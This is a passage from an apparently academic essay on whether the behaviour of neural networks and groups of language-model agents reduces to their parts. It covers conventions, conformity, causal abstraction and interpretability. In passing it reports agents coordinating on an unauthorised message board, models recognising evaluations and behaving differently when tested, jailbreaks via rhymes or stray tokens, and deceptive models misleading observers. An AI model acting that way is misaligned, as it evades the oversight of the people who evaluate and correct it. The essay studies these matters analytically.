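Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i will be in state k after a game with a partner in state j. The first term on the right accounts for agents that leave state k, and the double sum accounts for those that enter it. All the probabilities come from measurements on single agents and the rules of the game, yet the equation predicts which word a large group will adopt. The convention is therefore weakly emergent, and here researchers have carried out the derivation that Brodbeck's composition rules were supposed to make possible.

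The follow-up also found that interaction can reverse a preference. A single Llama agent prefers the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 62.6 per cent in the smallest groups shown to 100 per cent in the largest. Chance events early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but they cancel out in a large one. In Robertson's terms, who met whom is relevant to the convention only in small groups.

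The choice of model matters at any group size. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". The need to coordinate explains why each group agreed on a word, but not why it agreed on that particular word.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held to a letter they had already agreed on, by introducing a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. Once the minority was large enough, everyone else switched. The size required ranged from 2 per cent of the group for Llama 3, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2, which is a majority. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. A favoured letter was harder to overturn than a less favoured one.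 Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreed on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents formed conventions spontaneously. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. The agents may therefore have been reproducing research from their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that every model they asked treated the game as one against a single partner. Agents that simply stuck to their first successful choice would also have failed to agree, since different pairs start with different letters.

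Training on published research could well explain why agents repeat a letter that worked. It doesn't explain well why M beats Q, because no theory of coordination games favours either letter. The dispute affects how far the results apply to situations that no model has read about, but not ontological reducibility, since the agents' dispositions fix what the group does wherever they came from.

Agents have also communicated on a much larger scale. During an evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a shared message board that nobody had authorised, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

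### Parts that understand nothing

A single model contains no agents exchanging letters, so the comparison with a society becomes a metaphor. One obvious difference is that people understand many of the rules they follow, as Anna knows what a cheque is, while a neuron has no beliefs and only computes a weighted sum. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, think that this understanding separates societies from anthills. An anthill is complex because many simple parts interact, but nations and markets consist partly of meanings and would cease to exist if people stopped believing in them.

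This removes one reason to doubt meaning reducibility. Describing Anna's beliefs brought institutional words back into the translation, but nobody needs the word "refusal" to state a neuron's activation. A network's parts can therefore be described without the terms that a translation is supposed to eliminate. It is still difficult to find a condition, stated in terms of those parts, that means the same as "it refused".

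The difference matters less for explanatory autonomy. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List quotes Daniel Dennett's reminder that a person is made of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each "a mindless mechanism". If mindless parts ruled out higher-level explanations, we could not explain Anna's trip to the bank by saying that she wanted cash. Dennett's point suggests that a network and its parts are more like a person and her brain cells than a society and its members.

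Some social patterns don't depend on people understanding them. The residents in Schelling's model had no concept of a segregated line, and the agents in the naming game agreed on a letter even though each assumed it had only one partner. The comparison with networks therefore works better for patterns like segregation than for institutions like banks.

People also differ from the parts of a network in that social scientists can identify them before they have a theory. Schelling could count his residents before he asked how they would sort themselves. Researchers identify the features in an attribution graph through the analysis itself, and they have disagreed about how to divide up even a network that only does addition. Ontological reducibility still holds, because the model consists of its weights and activations however anyone groups them. But the claims about meaning and explanation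 become less definite. A translation into features uses terms that the next study may replace, and an explanation that cites a group of features may count as low-level compared with "it adds" and high-level compared with a list of weights.

Social scientists choose their units too. An economist may treat a household as an individual, and Lukes found that "facts about individuals" can include anything from brain states to voting. So societies and networks differ here in degree, though the difference is still large. People are both easy to pick out and useful in explanations, whereas the parts of a network that are easiest to pick out, single weights and neurons, are seldom useful.

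### One objective for every part

Schelling's residents each acted on their own preferences, and none of them aimed at the segregation that resulted. Training, by contrast, adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce the same loss. When a network adds correctly, its parts work together because training selected them for their joint effect.

This mostly supports explanatory autonomy. Training rewards right answers whatever mechanism produces them, so we have reason to expect networks with different weights to behave alike on familiar inputs. We have no such reason to expect two cities to turn out alike. But training puts little pressure on networks to behave alike on unfamiliar inputs or after damage, so differences in mechanism may show up there, and autonomy may fail. Zhong and colleagues' addition networks, for example, were equally accurate until the researchers removed most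 of their circles.

The contrast with societies is less sharp than this suggests. Developers train a language model in several stages with different objectives, and a company also selects and trains its staff for a common purpose. An objective may also leave much of the model's organisation open. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* reports that models rewarded only for accurate reasoning became more conversational. The objective explains why the answers improved, but it doesn't by itself explain why the models reached them by debate.

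### Papers that neurons cannot read

People react to facts about their own society, as they did to inflation in Lucas's example. In a physical system, Törnberg and Uitermark write, "the components do not read the papers written about them". They argue that there can be no strict laws of society, because people can notice a regularity and undo it.

Unlike people, artificial neurons don't change their behaviour in response to research about them, and a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. A finding about how the model responds to some kind of prompt will therefore still hold later, provided that the weights and the surrounding software are the same. This makes an autonomous explanation easier to establish for a network than for an economy, but it has no bearing on what either consists of.

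The best objection is that the whole model does read papers, in the sense that it trains on them. Törnberg and Uitermark use the term "theory leakage" for this problem, in which an agent in a simulation may already have learned the finding the simulation is meant to test. Barrie and Törnberg point out a similar problem with people, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games. Models can also recognise an evaluation, as Gemini seemed to do when it guessed that an AI safety researcher had written its prompt. Developers may also train the next model on papers about the current one.

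So reactions to social knowledge reappear in how whole models behave and in how they change from one version to the next, though not in the neurons. An explanation such as "it refuses dangerous requests" may then hold only when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. This is a background condition of the kind Robertson allows, like the economists' condition about what people expect.

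### Copies and replacements

Nobody can rerun the 1960s with a different monetary policy, but Flint and colleagues ran their simulated groups 1,000 times, and interpretability researchers can change one activation while keeping everything else the same. Such experiments provide better evidence for many claims about networks. For example, researchers can check supervenience by running identical copies, and test for autonomy by varying what realises a higher-level state.

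Because a model can be copied exactly, a defender of higher-level explanations also cannot argue that the lower-level details are unavailable. Historians often have to cite institutions because they cannot find out what every individual did, but anyone can inspect every number in a model whose weights are public. The defender must therefore show that the details are irrelevant.

Even a perfect copy of a system does not explain its behaviour. In traditional simulations of societies, as Törnberg and Uitermark note, researchers know why an agent acted because they wrote its rule. If the agent is a language model, the reason lies somewhere in billions of weights. Also, a thousand runs of one model provide evidence only about that model. For example, it would be wrong to predict from groups of Qwen agents that Llama agents would settle on "her".

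Institutions also differ from networks in that they outlast their members. A court can keep its rules and habits after all its judges have retired. Statements about the court therefore cannot be translated into statements about particular judges, and an explanation that cites the court's rules still applies when the judges change. A network in use keeps the same weights, and if developers retrain it, they usually call the result a new version. One of the best arguments for autonomy in the social case therefore seems not to apply to networks.

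But parts do get replaced during training. The network that learned to add modulo 113 gradually switched from memorised answers to rotation, and the description "it gets its training sums right" stayed true throughout this complete change of mechanism.

Groups of models are a more literal counterpart to the court. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that had no memory. At each step, one agent saw the others' current opinions and stated which of two opinions it supported. In one experiment, the agents chose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, and a balanced group of Gemma agents always moved towards the first. The researchers then added 35 stubborn agents that always supported the second. The group switched to the second opinion and kept it after the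 stubborn agents had gone, although no remaining agent could remember them. Because the agents had no memories, replacing them one by one with fresh copies holding the same opinions would not have affected the group's later behaviour.

### One curve for nine models

De Marzo and colleagues also provide evidence for what survives of the comparison, which is chiefly multiple realisation and robustness. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions. Let m be the number of agents that support opinion A minus the number that support B, divided by the size of the group. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent would support A was close to

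P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures how far it leans towards A by itself. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1 (invented values). In an evenly divided group, m is 0 and an agent supports A with a probability of about 0.60. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to about 0.06. Conformity therefore keeps a large majority for B in place, even though the agents lean towards A.

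The nine networks have different weights, and physicists use the same formula for the atoms of a magnet, which tend to line up with one another. If the formula held exactly, anyone who knew β, h and m could ignore which model the agents ran, and the explanation in terms of conformity and leaning would pass Robertson's test.

A flexible S-shaped curve fits many kinds of data, so the fit alone is modest evidence. A better test is whether β and h predict something else. De Marzo and colleagues used them to calculate which groups could get stuck on the opinion they would not otherwise choose. They then started groups with a large majority for that opinion, and the calculation correctly predicted which groups kept it and which moved back.

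The two numbers, β and h, do not explain why their values differ between models and topics. Groups of Gemma agents could get stuck on the question about gender, but groups of agents using a small Llama model could not, and neither could Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels. To explain the differences in β and h, researchers would have to study the models' training or their components.

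### Companies and AI systems as agents

List, who with Kai Spiekermann defended social-level explanations of robust regularities, compares AI systems with organised groups in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has the property. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and some theories of international relations treat states in the same way. List uses this indispensability argument against the view that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for a statement about its managers and shareholders.

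List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Companies and AI systems can both meet these conditions. He suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronics. In the later paper on free will, he adds that considering only an AI system's low-level algorithms would not adequately capture its abilities.

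This comparison avoids most of the differences between people and neurons because it compares one whole with another. Unlike a network's neurons, a company's staff understand their instructions, but the word "agent" may explain the behaviour of both the company and the network. List doesn't apply the word to every group. Pedestrians on the same street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, even though they act together. By this standard, the groups in the naming game are probably not agents either. They had a convention, but saying that the group wanted everyone to use M would add nothing to the explanation given by the individual agents' responses to their histories.

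The argument is weakest where it requires agent-level explanations to be indispensable. An explanation can be autonomous even if we could manage without it. Suppose researchers could explain all of an AI system's choices in terms of its circuits. "It did this because it wanted to win" might still be an adequate explanation, but it would no longer be indispensable, and List's reason for believing that the system really wants things would be weaker. So multiple realisation and robustness support the use of agent-level explanations more directly than they support the reality of the agent.

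### Other people's cover letters

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare models with societies in a different way. They class large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to regard the models primarily as agents. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know and want, so a producer can act on it without understanding the whole economy. A language model likewise condenses an enormous body of text, loses much of the detail, and makes the rest available in new forms.

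On this view, part of the explanation of a model's behaviour lies outside the network. Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

To see what this adds, suppose that models from several companies all open cover letters with the same stock phrase. For any one of them, the weights and the prompt fix the probability of the phrase, and the history of the weights makes no further difference:

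P(phrase | weights, prompt and training text) = P(phrase | weights and prompt)

The training text does not challenge ontological reducibility, because it affects the output only through the weights. But the weights of one model cannot explain why models with quite different weights agree. If they all produce the same phrase because they trained on human-written letters that contain it, that fact explains the agreement without mentioning any components, and listing each model's circuits would not improve the explanation.

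Farrell and colleagues' doubts about agency fit later evidence less well. In March 2025 they wrote that AI systems were still very far from the human ability to act on a changing world and set new goals. METR investigated agents that coordinated their efforts over several days, and it is hard to describe such agents as only a way of consulting other people's writing. The two views are compatible if we drop the claim that models are not agents. A company can be an agent in List's sense while depending on prices, laws and account books that other people produced, and a language model may depend on other people's writing in the same way.

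## When is a description of the parts enough?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that engineers already know the structure of a neural network because they designed and built it. Engineers also know what the network is for and which mathematical function it is supposed to approximate. People who want a description of a model's parts usually assume, by contrast, that nobody has one yet. Guest and colleagues regard talk of black boxes as mystification that helps to sell AI. They accept that nobody can predict everything a network will do, but they say the same is true of pendulums and databases, which experts understand well.

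The blogger kripken replies with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Guest and colleagues' list covers the task and the implementation but leaves out the algorithm. Suppose you have bet that you can beat a chess program. You know that it plays chess, and you have access to the computer it runs on, but neither helps you play. If you learn that the program looks only three moves ahead, you can prepare a threat that takes four moves.

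In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) make a similar distinction for networks. Programmers choose the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the training procedure, but the structure that needs explaining develops during training. The network that adds modulo 113 supports this, since researchers could read every weight and still disagree about how its neurons add.

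According to kripken, the preprint also raises the question of why someone who understands one artificial neuron would not understand thousands. One answer is that neurons can do things together that none of them can do alone. For example, a few neurons in two layers can compute "exclusive or", which no single neuron of the usual kind can do, whatever its weights. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of incompatible accounts of how such a network computed this function.

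Guest and colleagues accept that the data the model has stored remain unknown. But a model cannot store so much text word for word, so it has to compress it, and, as kripken points out, compression requires an algorithm. The experiments on misalignment also suggest that the data are only part of what we don't know. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, changing only the random seed doubled the effect of the data.

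Guest and colleagues are right that ignorance of a network's algorithm is not evidence of a mind, or of anything else beyond its weights and activations. Their argument supports ontological reducibility, but it doesn't show that anyone has already explained the network's behaviour.

### Explanations that people can grasp

Researchers can measure every number in a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, but they still don't understand what the network does. Guest and colleagues start from these facts, and so do Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who draw the opposite conclusion in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network that has learned general patterns contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract.

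An explanation is faithful, in one sense, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. Giving the same output is not enough. When Claude 3.5 Haiku says it added two numbers by carrying the 1, the method it describes gives the right answer but is not faithful in this sense.

Extracting an explanation is of little use if nobody can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that people can the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which play a part in a model's computation but that no human could grasp even with help. The pixel property that makes the imaginary StopSignDetector blink might be one.

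Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture and offer no argument that it is true. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it, and invite others to make it precise enough to prove or refute. The experiments so far don't settle it. A model trained to do modular addition turned out to use trigonometry that people already knew, but attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried. The large error terms in some of the failures may mean that the transcoder was poor or that the model was using a concept nobody could name, and the graphs don't show which.

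If the optimists are right, an AI system's behaviour has an explanation in terms of components that people can understand, but that explanation needn't be better than one in terms of the whole system. For example, people can understand the clock algorithm, but "it adds" was already enough to explain the network's answers.

The best argument for looking inside an AI system is that it can reveal unexpected failures. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label that says "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask us to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

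Once researchers have this explanation, though, they hardly need to mention the neurons to state it. "CLIP treats the written name of a thing much like a picture of it" describes the whole model and predicts the same mistakes. The neurons were important in finding the explanation and are still evidence for it, but that doesn't make them part of the best statement of it.

A good explanation doesn't have to trace a mechanism step by step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as requiring explanations that refer to real entities in the model and leave no gaps in the chain of causes. They note that Varma and colleagues' account of grokking may not meet this definition, because it relies on a hypothetical measure of circuit efficiency. Yet that account correctly predicted that a network could go back to memorising.

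### Weather forecasts and jailbreaks

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI researchers should follow the example of meteorologists, who forecast the weather without following every molecule in the atmosphere. Interpretability researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, but the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such an explanation exists. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, a much smaller model could presumably have done the same job.

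The addition network supports the last step of this argument. A few lines of trigonometry describe most of what it does, and it performed better once researchers removed the rest. The argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone will find a short explanation of everything a language model does, but much less reason to doubt that particular outcomes, such as the answer 95, have short explanations.

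The essay recommends representation engineering, in which researchers read and change patterns of activity spread across many neurons. But these patterns, such as the direction that Soligo and colleagues removed from misaligned models, are also components. So the essay disagrees with mechanistic interpretability largely about how big the components in an explanation should be, and less about whether explanations should mention components.

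AI Frontiers also warns that any compressed account of a model will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good objection to mechanistic explanations, and it applies at least as well to higher-level ones. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a forum post, expresses the hope that researchers will find something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. A commenter replies that a one-sentence rhyme may be enough to jailbreak a model (get round its safety training). A variable that averages over millions of weights would not reveal this. Li and colleagues similarly found that a few random tokens at the end of a question greatly changed how harmful the answers were.

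Krakauer and colleagues ask for specific higher-level variables that screen off the weights and activations, because an analogy with the weather cannot show that language models have useful variables of this kind. They think everyday psychology largely meets this standard for people, since we often predict what others will do from their beliefs and desires without knowing anything about their neurons. They find the evidence that language models meet it incomplete.

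Their standard also makes it harder to choose between studying the whole and studying the parts. Showing that a higher-level variable screens off the details requires varying the details and checking that the outcome stays the same. De Marzo and colleagues came close to this when they fitted the same two-number formula to nine different models, but no comparable pair of numbers is known for refusing or lying.

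### One network, several questions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the idea that a network has one true set of parts. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders find that a single feature may split into several finer ones, depending on how they set up the autoencoder. They often treat this as a problem, but Williams and colleagues argue that it is a problem only if exactly one division is correct.

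Biologists study living systems at many levels, including ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules. One biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity while another investigates its mechanism. Williams and colleagues conclude that a mechanistic explanation need not be a low-level one, and that interpretability researchers can therefore dismiss the charge of reductionism. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models suited to different purposes.

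*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, classifies explanations by their level of organisation, their mode of analysis, the period they cover and how far they generalise. Grokking, one of its examples, shows why the period matters. The clock algorithm describes what a trained network does with two numbers, while the competition between memorising and generalising circuits explains how the network came to work that way. Both accounts can be true, and neither is a more detailed version of the other.

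Pluralism works less well when two explanations answer the same question, as when Chughtai and colleagues disagreed with Stander and colleagues about how a network combines shuffles. Calling their accounts different perspectives would end the investigation too early. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with this disagreement and propose criteria for settling such cases, including accuracy, simplicity and the ability to connect seemingly unrelated observations. McCracken and colleagues' later account has an advantage on the last criterion because it covers clocks, pizzas and cosets together.

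Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each model has a unique ideal explanation, which is hard to reconcile with pluralism. But they accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on how much precision that person needs and what the explanation is for, so the two views are closer in practice than they sound. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs more detail than someone who only wants to steer its tone.

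Google DeepMind's interpretability team has gone further towards judging explanations by their uses. AI Frontiers reports that in March 2025 the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results, including doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Late in 2025 the team announced a broader shift to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It would start from problems that matter for safety and measure whether a method helped, and would no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had worked on the study that recovered the clock algorithm.

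This may well be the best use of the team's time, but a method can be useful without explaining anything. A probe that reliably detected lies would be valuable even if nobody knew what it was responding to. Conversely, a correct explanation of how a small network adds might never help make a language model safer.

### An algorithm with three variables

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what researchers mean when they say, as they often do, that a network "runs" or "implements" an algorithm. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published the basic definitions in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted them for neural networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues use a simple task to explain and test causal abstraction.

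The network receives four objects. It must answer "true" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One algorithm for this has three variables:

L = (object 1 equals object 2)

R = (object 3 equals object 4)

Y = (L equals R)

L and R are the intermediate results, and Y is the answer. A network may get every answer right using a different algorithm, so to show that it runs this one, researchers have to find one part of its activations that plays the role of L and another that plays the role of R.

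The researchers test a candidate by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose the objects are A, A, B, C. L is true and R is false, so the answer is false. With the objects D, E, F, F, L is false and R is true, so the answer is again false. Now they run the network on A, A, B, C, but replace the activations of the supposed L part with those from the run on D, E, F, F. If they have found the right part, L is now false and R is still false, so the network should answer "true", although it answered "false" to both original inputs.

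The general requirement is that

network(x, with the L part copied from x′) = algorithm(x, with L set to its value for x′)

and likewise for R, and for both together. Researchers measure the left side and calculate the right. The share of swaps in which the two sides agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A test like this can distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. Suppose the supposed L part actually stores object 1, and the network works out everything else in a single later step. Copying that part from a run on D, D, F, G into a run on A, A, B, C would make the network compare D with A, find a mismatch and answer "true". If the part stored L, the answer would remain "false", because L is true for both inputs.

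Causal abstraction is closely related to Robertson's test for autonomy. Many different activation patterns correspond to "L is true". If the equation holds for every swap, which of these patterns occurs makes no difference to the answer. The algorithm then explains the network's answers for the states the swaps cover, and further detail about the activations would not improve the explanation.

### A match for almost any network

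A network may not keep L in its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore transform the activations, h, with a reversible function called an alignment map, φ. They make the swap among the transformed numbers and then reverse the transformation:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the L numbers replaced)

If φ changes nothing, L must occupy separate neurons. If φ is a rotation, L can lie along directions that span many neurons, as most interpretability research assumes. But the definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be much more complicated, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information in ways that a rotation would miss.

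Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, provided some other conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. Each layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and for every possible answer there must be some state of the layer that produces it. The network also needs room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close enough to meeting these conditions.

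Roughly, the result holds because φ can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. The activations identify the input, so φ can recover the input, calculate L from it and store that value separately. After the swap, the inverse of φ can return a layer state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The network only has to keep a record of the input and have some way to produce each answer.

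The experiments suggest this is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. When Sutter and colleagues used rotations on a three-layer network trained to compare pairs, the match was much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept L and R separate there. With a more powerful φ, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. They also matched the algorithm to untrained networks with random weights, with over 80 per cent accuracy.

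The results were similar for Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million weights, never learned the task, yet the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most powerful φ, the algorithm matched it almost perfectly from the start.

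The theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can find a suitable φ from limited data, or that that φ will work on new inputs. The algorithm that stores object 1 never did better than about 50 per cent, probably because the φ that Sutter and colleagues used was not powerful enough.

Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988. He argued that if we are free to choose how physical states map to computational ones, every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Critics replied that the mapping must also hold for what the object would have done in other circumstances. Causal abstraction includes a similar requirement, because researchers intervene on the network. Sutter and colleagues proved that this requirement is not enough without some restriction on the mapping.

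One possible restriction is to penalise complicated maps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a score for explanations that subtracts complexity from accuracy:

score = log P(data | explanation) − complexity

Suppose a simple map gives the result of each swap a probability of 0.9, and a complicated map gives it 0.999 (invented numbers). Over 10,000 swaps, the complicated map saves 10,000 × log₂(0.999/0.9), or about 1,500 bits, in describing the results. If the map itself takes more than 1,500 extra bits to describe, as it would with thousands of weights, the simple map gives the shorter total description. Over 10 million swaps, the saving grows to about 1.5 million bits, and the complicated map might give the shorter total. The penalty for a map's length therefore helps when data are scarce, but with enough data it no longer excludes a map that does the computation itself.

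Comparing a network before and after training is a more useful check. The most powerful φ did about equally well on the largest Pythia model before and after training, so its success is no evidence of what the model learned. A linear φ came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model improved at the task. This is some evidence that the trained model has a state for the order of the names, but only if we are right to expect such states to have a simple form.

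Robertson's test needs a similar safeguard, because someone free to choose any collection of activation patterns as M can always find one that satisfies the equation. Woodward's requirement that causes be distinct from their effects rules out the obvious cases but may not rule out subtler ones. To be convincing, a higher-level state should either be related to the activations in a fairly simple way or be supported by independent evidence. Money, for example, has no simple physical description, but we have plenty of other evidence that people use it.

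### Whether the parts do all the causing

A reductionist might accept that higher-level explanations are convenient and still deny that they identify causes. This is the exclusion argument that critics raised about interest rates. Its best-known defender was Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind (and not the Daria Kim who wrote about emergence in neural networks). Applied to a model that refuses a request, his version goes as follows:

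1. The model's activations, together with its weights, are a sufficient cause of the refusal.
2. An effect does not have a second sufficient cause as well, except in unusual cases, as when two assassins shoot the same victim at once.
3. The state of having classified the request as dangerous is not identical with the activations, because other activations could have realised it.
4. The refusal is not one of the unusual cases.

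If the parts do all the causing, higher-level states cause nothing, so the classification seems not to have caused the refusal.

Kim used the argument to challenge philosophers who accept ontological reducibility but resist any closer identification of mind and brain. One reply is to reject the third premise and say that, on this occasion, the classification was identical to that pattern of activation, and so caused whatever the pattern caused. This is the token identity that a reductionist could propose for lies, and it doesn't require a translation.

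The argument also applies to the components that interpretability researchers study. Different patterns of voltage on different chips can realise the same activation. If multiple realisation means that the classification has no causal power, then the activation seems to have none either, and only the physics of the chip causes anything. Kim's partial answer was that a table weighing ten kilograms can do things that none of its parts can do alone, and its weight doesn't compete with theirs because it consists of them. In the same way, a circuit may keep its causal power if it is considered as a particular arrangement of neurons, but it isn't clear that this works for a feature that researchers identify by its role, such as "the feature for danger". So the exclusion argument gives no reason to prefer explanations by features to explanations by what the model does.

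Christian List and Peter Menzies replied in 2009 that the argument depends on what we mean by a cause. On their account, a cause makes a difference to its effect. The effect occurs if the cause is present, and would not have occurred if the cause had been absent.

In the invented example, three activation patterns, m₁, m₂ and m₃, can each realise the classification of a request as dangerous. Setting aside the few cases in which the model fails to refuse, suppose a user names a poison, which produces m₁, and the model refuses. Without the classification, the model would not have refused, so the classification made a difference. But if the user had instead hinted at the poison earlier in the conversation, m₃ would have occurred in place of m₁ and the model would still have refused, so m₁ did not make the difference. Here the higher-level state excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse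 of Kim's conclusion.

The result changes when we explain a different outcome. If we ask why the model named a chemical in its refusal, m₁ matters, because m₂ and m₃ rarely lead the model to name one. List and Menzies therefore treat exclusion as holding only in some cases, depending on whether the effect is sensitive to how the higher-level state is realised.

Their verdicts depend on which alternative we consider. If m₁ had been absent because the user had asked for a cake recipe, the model would not have refused, so on that comparison m₁ made a difference too. In ordinary life it can be hard to say which alternative is relevant, but researchers who study a network can avoid some of this difficulty by overwriting m₁ with a pattern they choose and reporting the comparison they made.

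A defender of Kim can still object that one event may produce another without making a difference to whether it happens. Suppose an assassin kills someone, and a second assassin would have done so if the first had not. The first assassin made no difference to whether the victim died, but he was still the killer. Similarly, m₁ may have produced the refusal even though m₃ would have produced it otherwise. This is a serious objection to List and Menzies' account of causation. It is a weaker objection to explanatory autonomy, which requires only that adding m₁ would not improve the explanation. Someone could agree with Kim that the activations alone produce the refusal and still explain it by the classification.

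### What the parts add in each case

In the table below, the parts are people in the social cases, whole models in the groups of agents, and components in the rest. The last column gives something that a description of the parts predicts but the higher-level explanation in the same row does not.

| Case | Nothing beyond the parts? | Do statements translate? | Enough at the higher level to explain | What the parts help to predict |
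|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling's segregated line | Yes | Yes, a cluster is a run of similar residents | Why neighbours are mostly alike | Where each cluster forms |
| Banks and interest rates | Yes, if material objects count as parts | Probably not | Why inflation fell | When the usual pattern will break down because people expect something different |
| Network that adds | Yes | Nearly, given a list of which token stands for which number | Why 110 and 8 give 5 | Which sums fail when only one circle is left |
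| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | No known translation | Why 36 + 59 gives 95 | That suppressing "ends in 6" spoils the last digit and not the tens |
| Lying | Yes, if the surroundings count | No, on present evidence | Why a model tells the President one thing and a colleague another | Little that is reliable so far |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | No known translation | Why bad advice about cars leads to advice to rob a bank | Part of the effect of stray tokens on an answer |
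| Groups of AI agents | Yes, with the rules for who meets whom | Yes, a convention is a choice that everyone makes | Why a large majority keeps its opinion | That groups will prefer M to Q when a new agent does not |

The answers in the second column hardly vary, so they cannot account for the differences in the other columns. Translation doesn't account for them either. It succeeds for Schelling's line and for the groups of agents, but both still have a higher-level explanation that leaves out who moved or met, and when.

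For the networks, the extra predictions mostly concern damage, deliberate interference and unusual inputs. Someone who uses a model for everyday work may seldom need them, but someone trying to break it, or to stop others from breaking it, mainly needs these. "It adds" completely explains an answer for the everyday user, but it is little help in predicting the model's next failure.

An account of a model's parts would be most useful for detecting lies, but this is also where such accounts have been least successful so far. A deceptive model would use its words and actions to mislead observers, so a probe that detected lies without relying on either would predict something that no study of the model's behaviour could. Testing such a probe requires well-labelled examples of lying, which Smith and colleagues found to be lacking.
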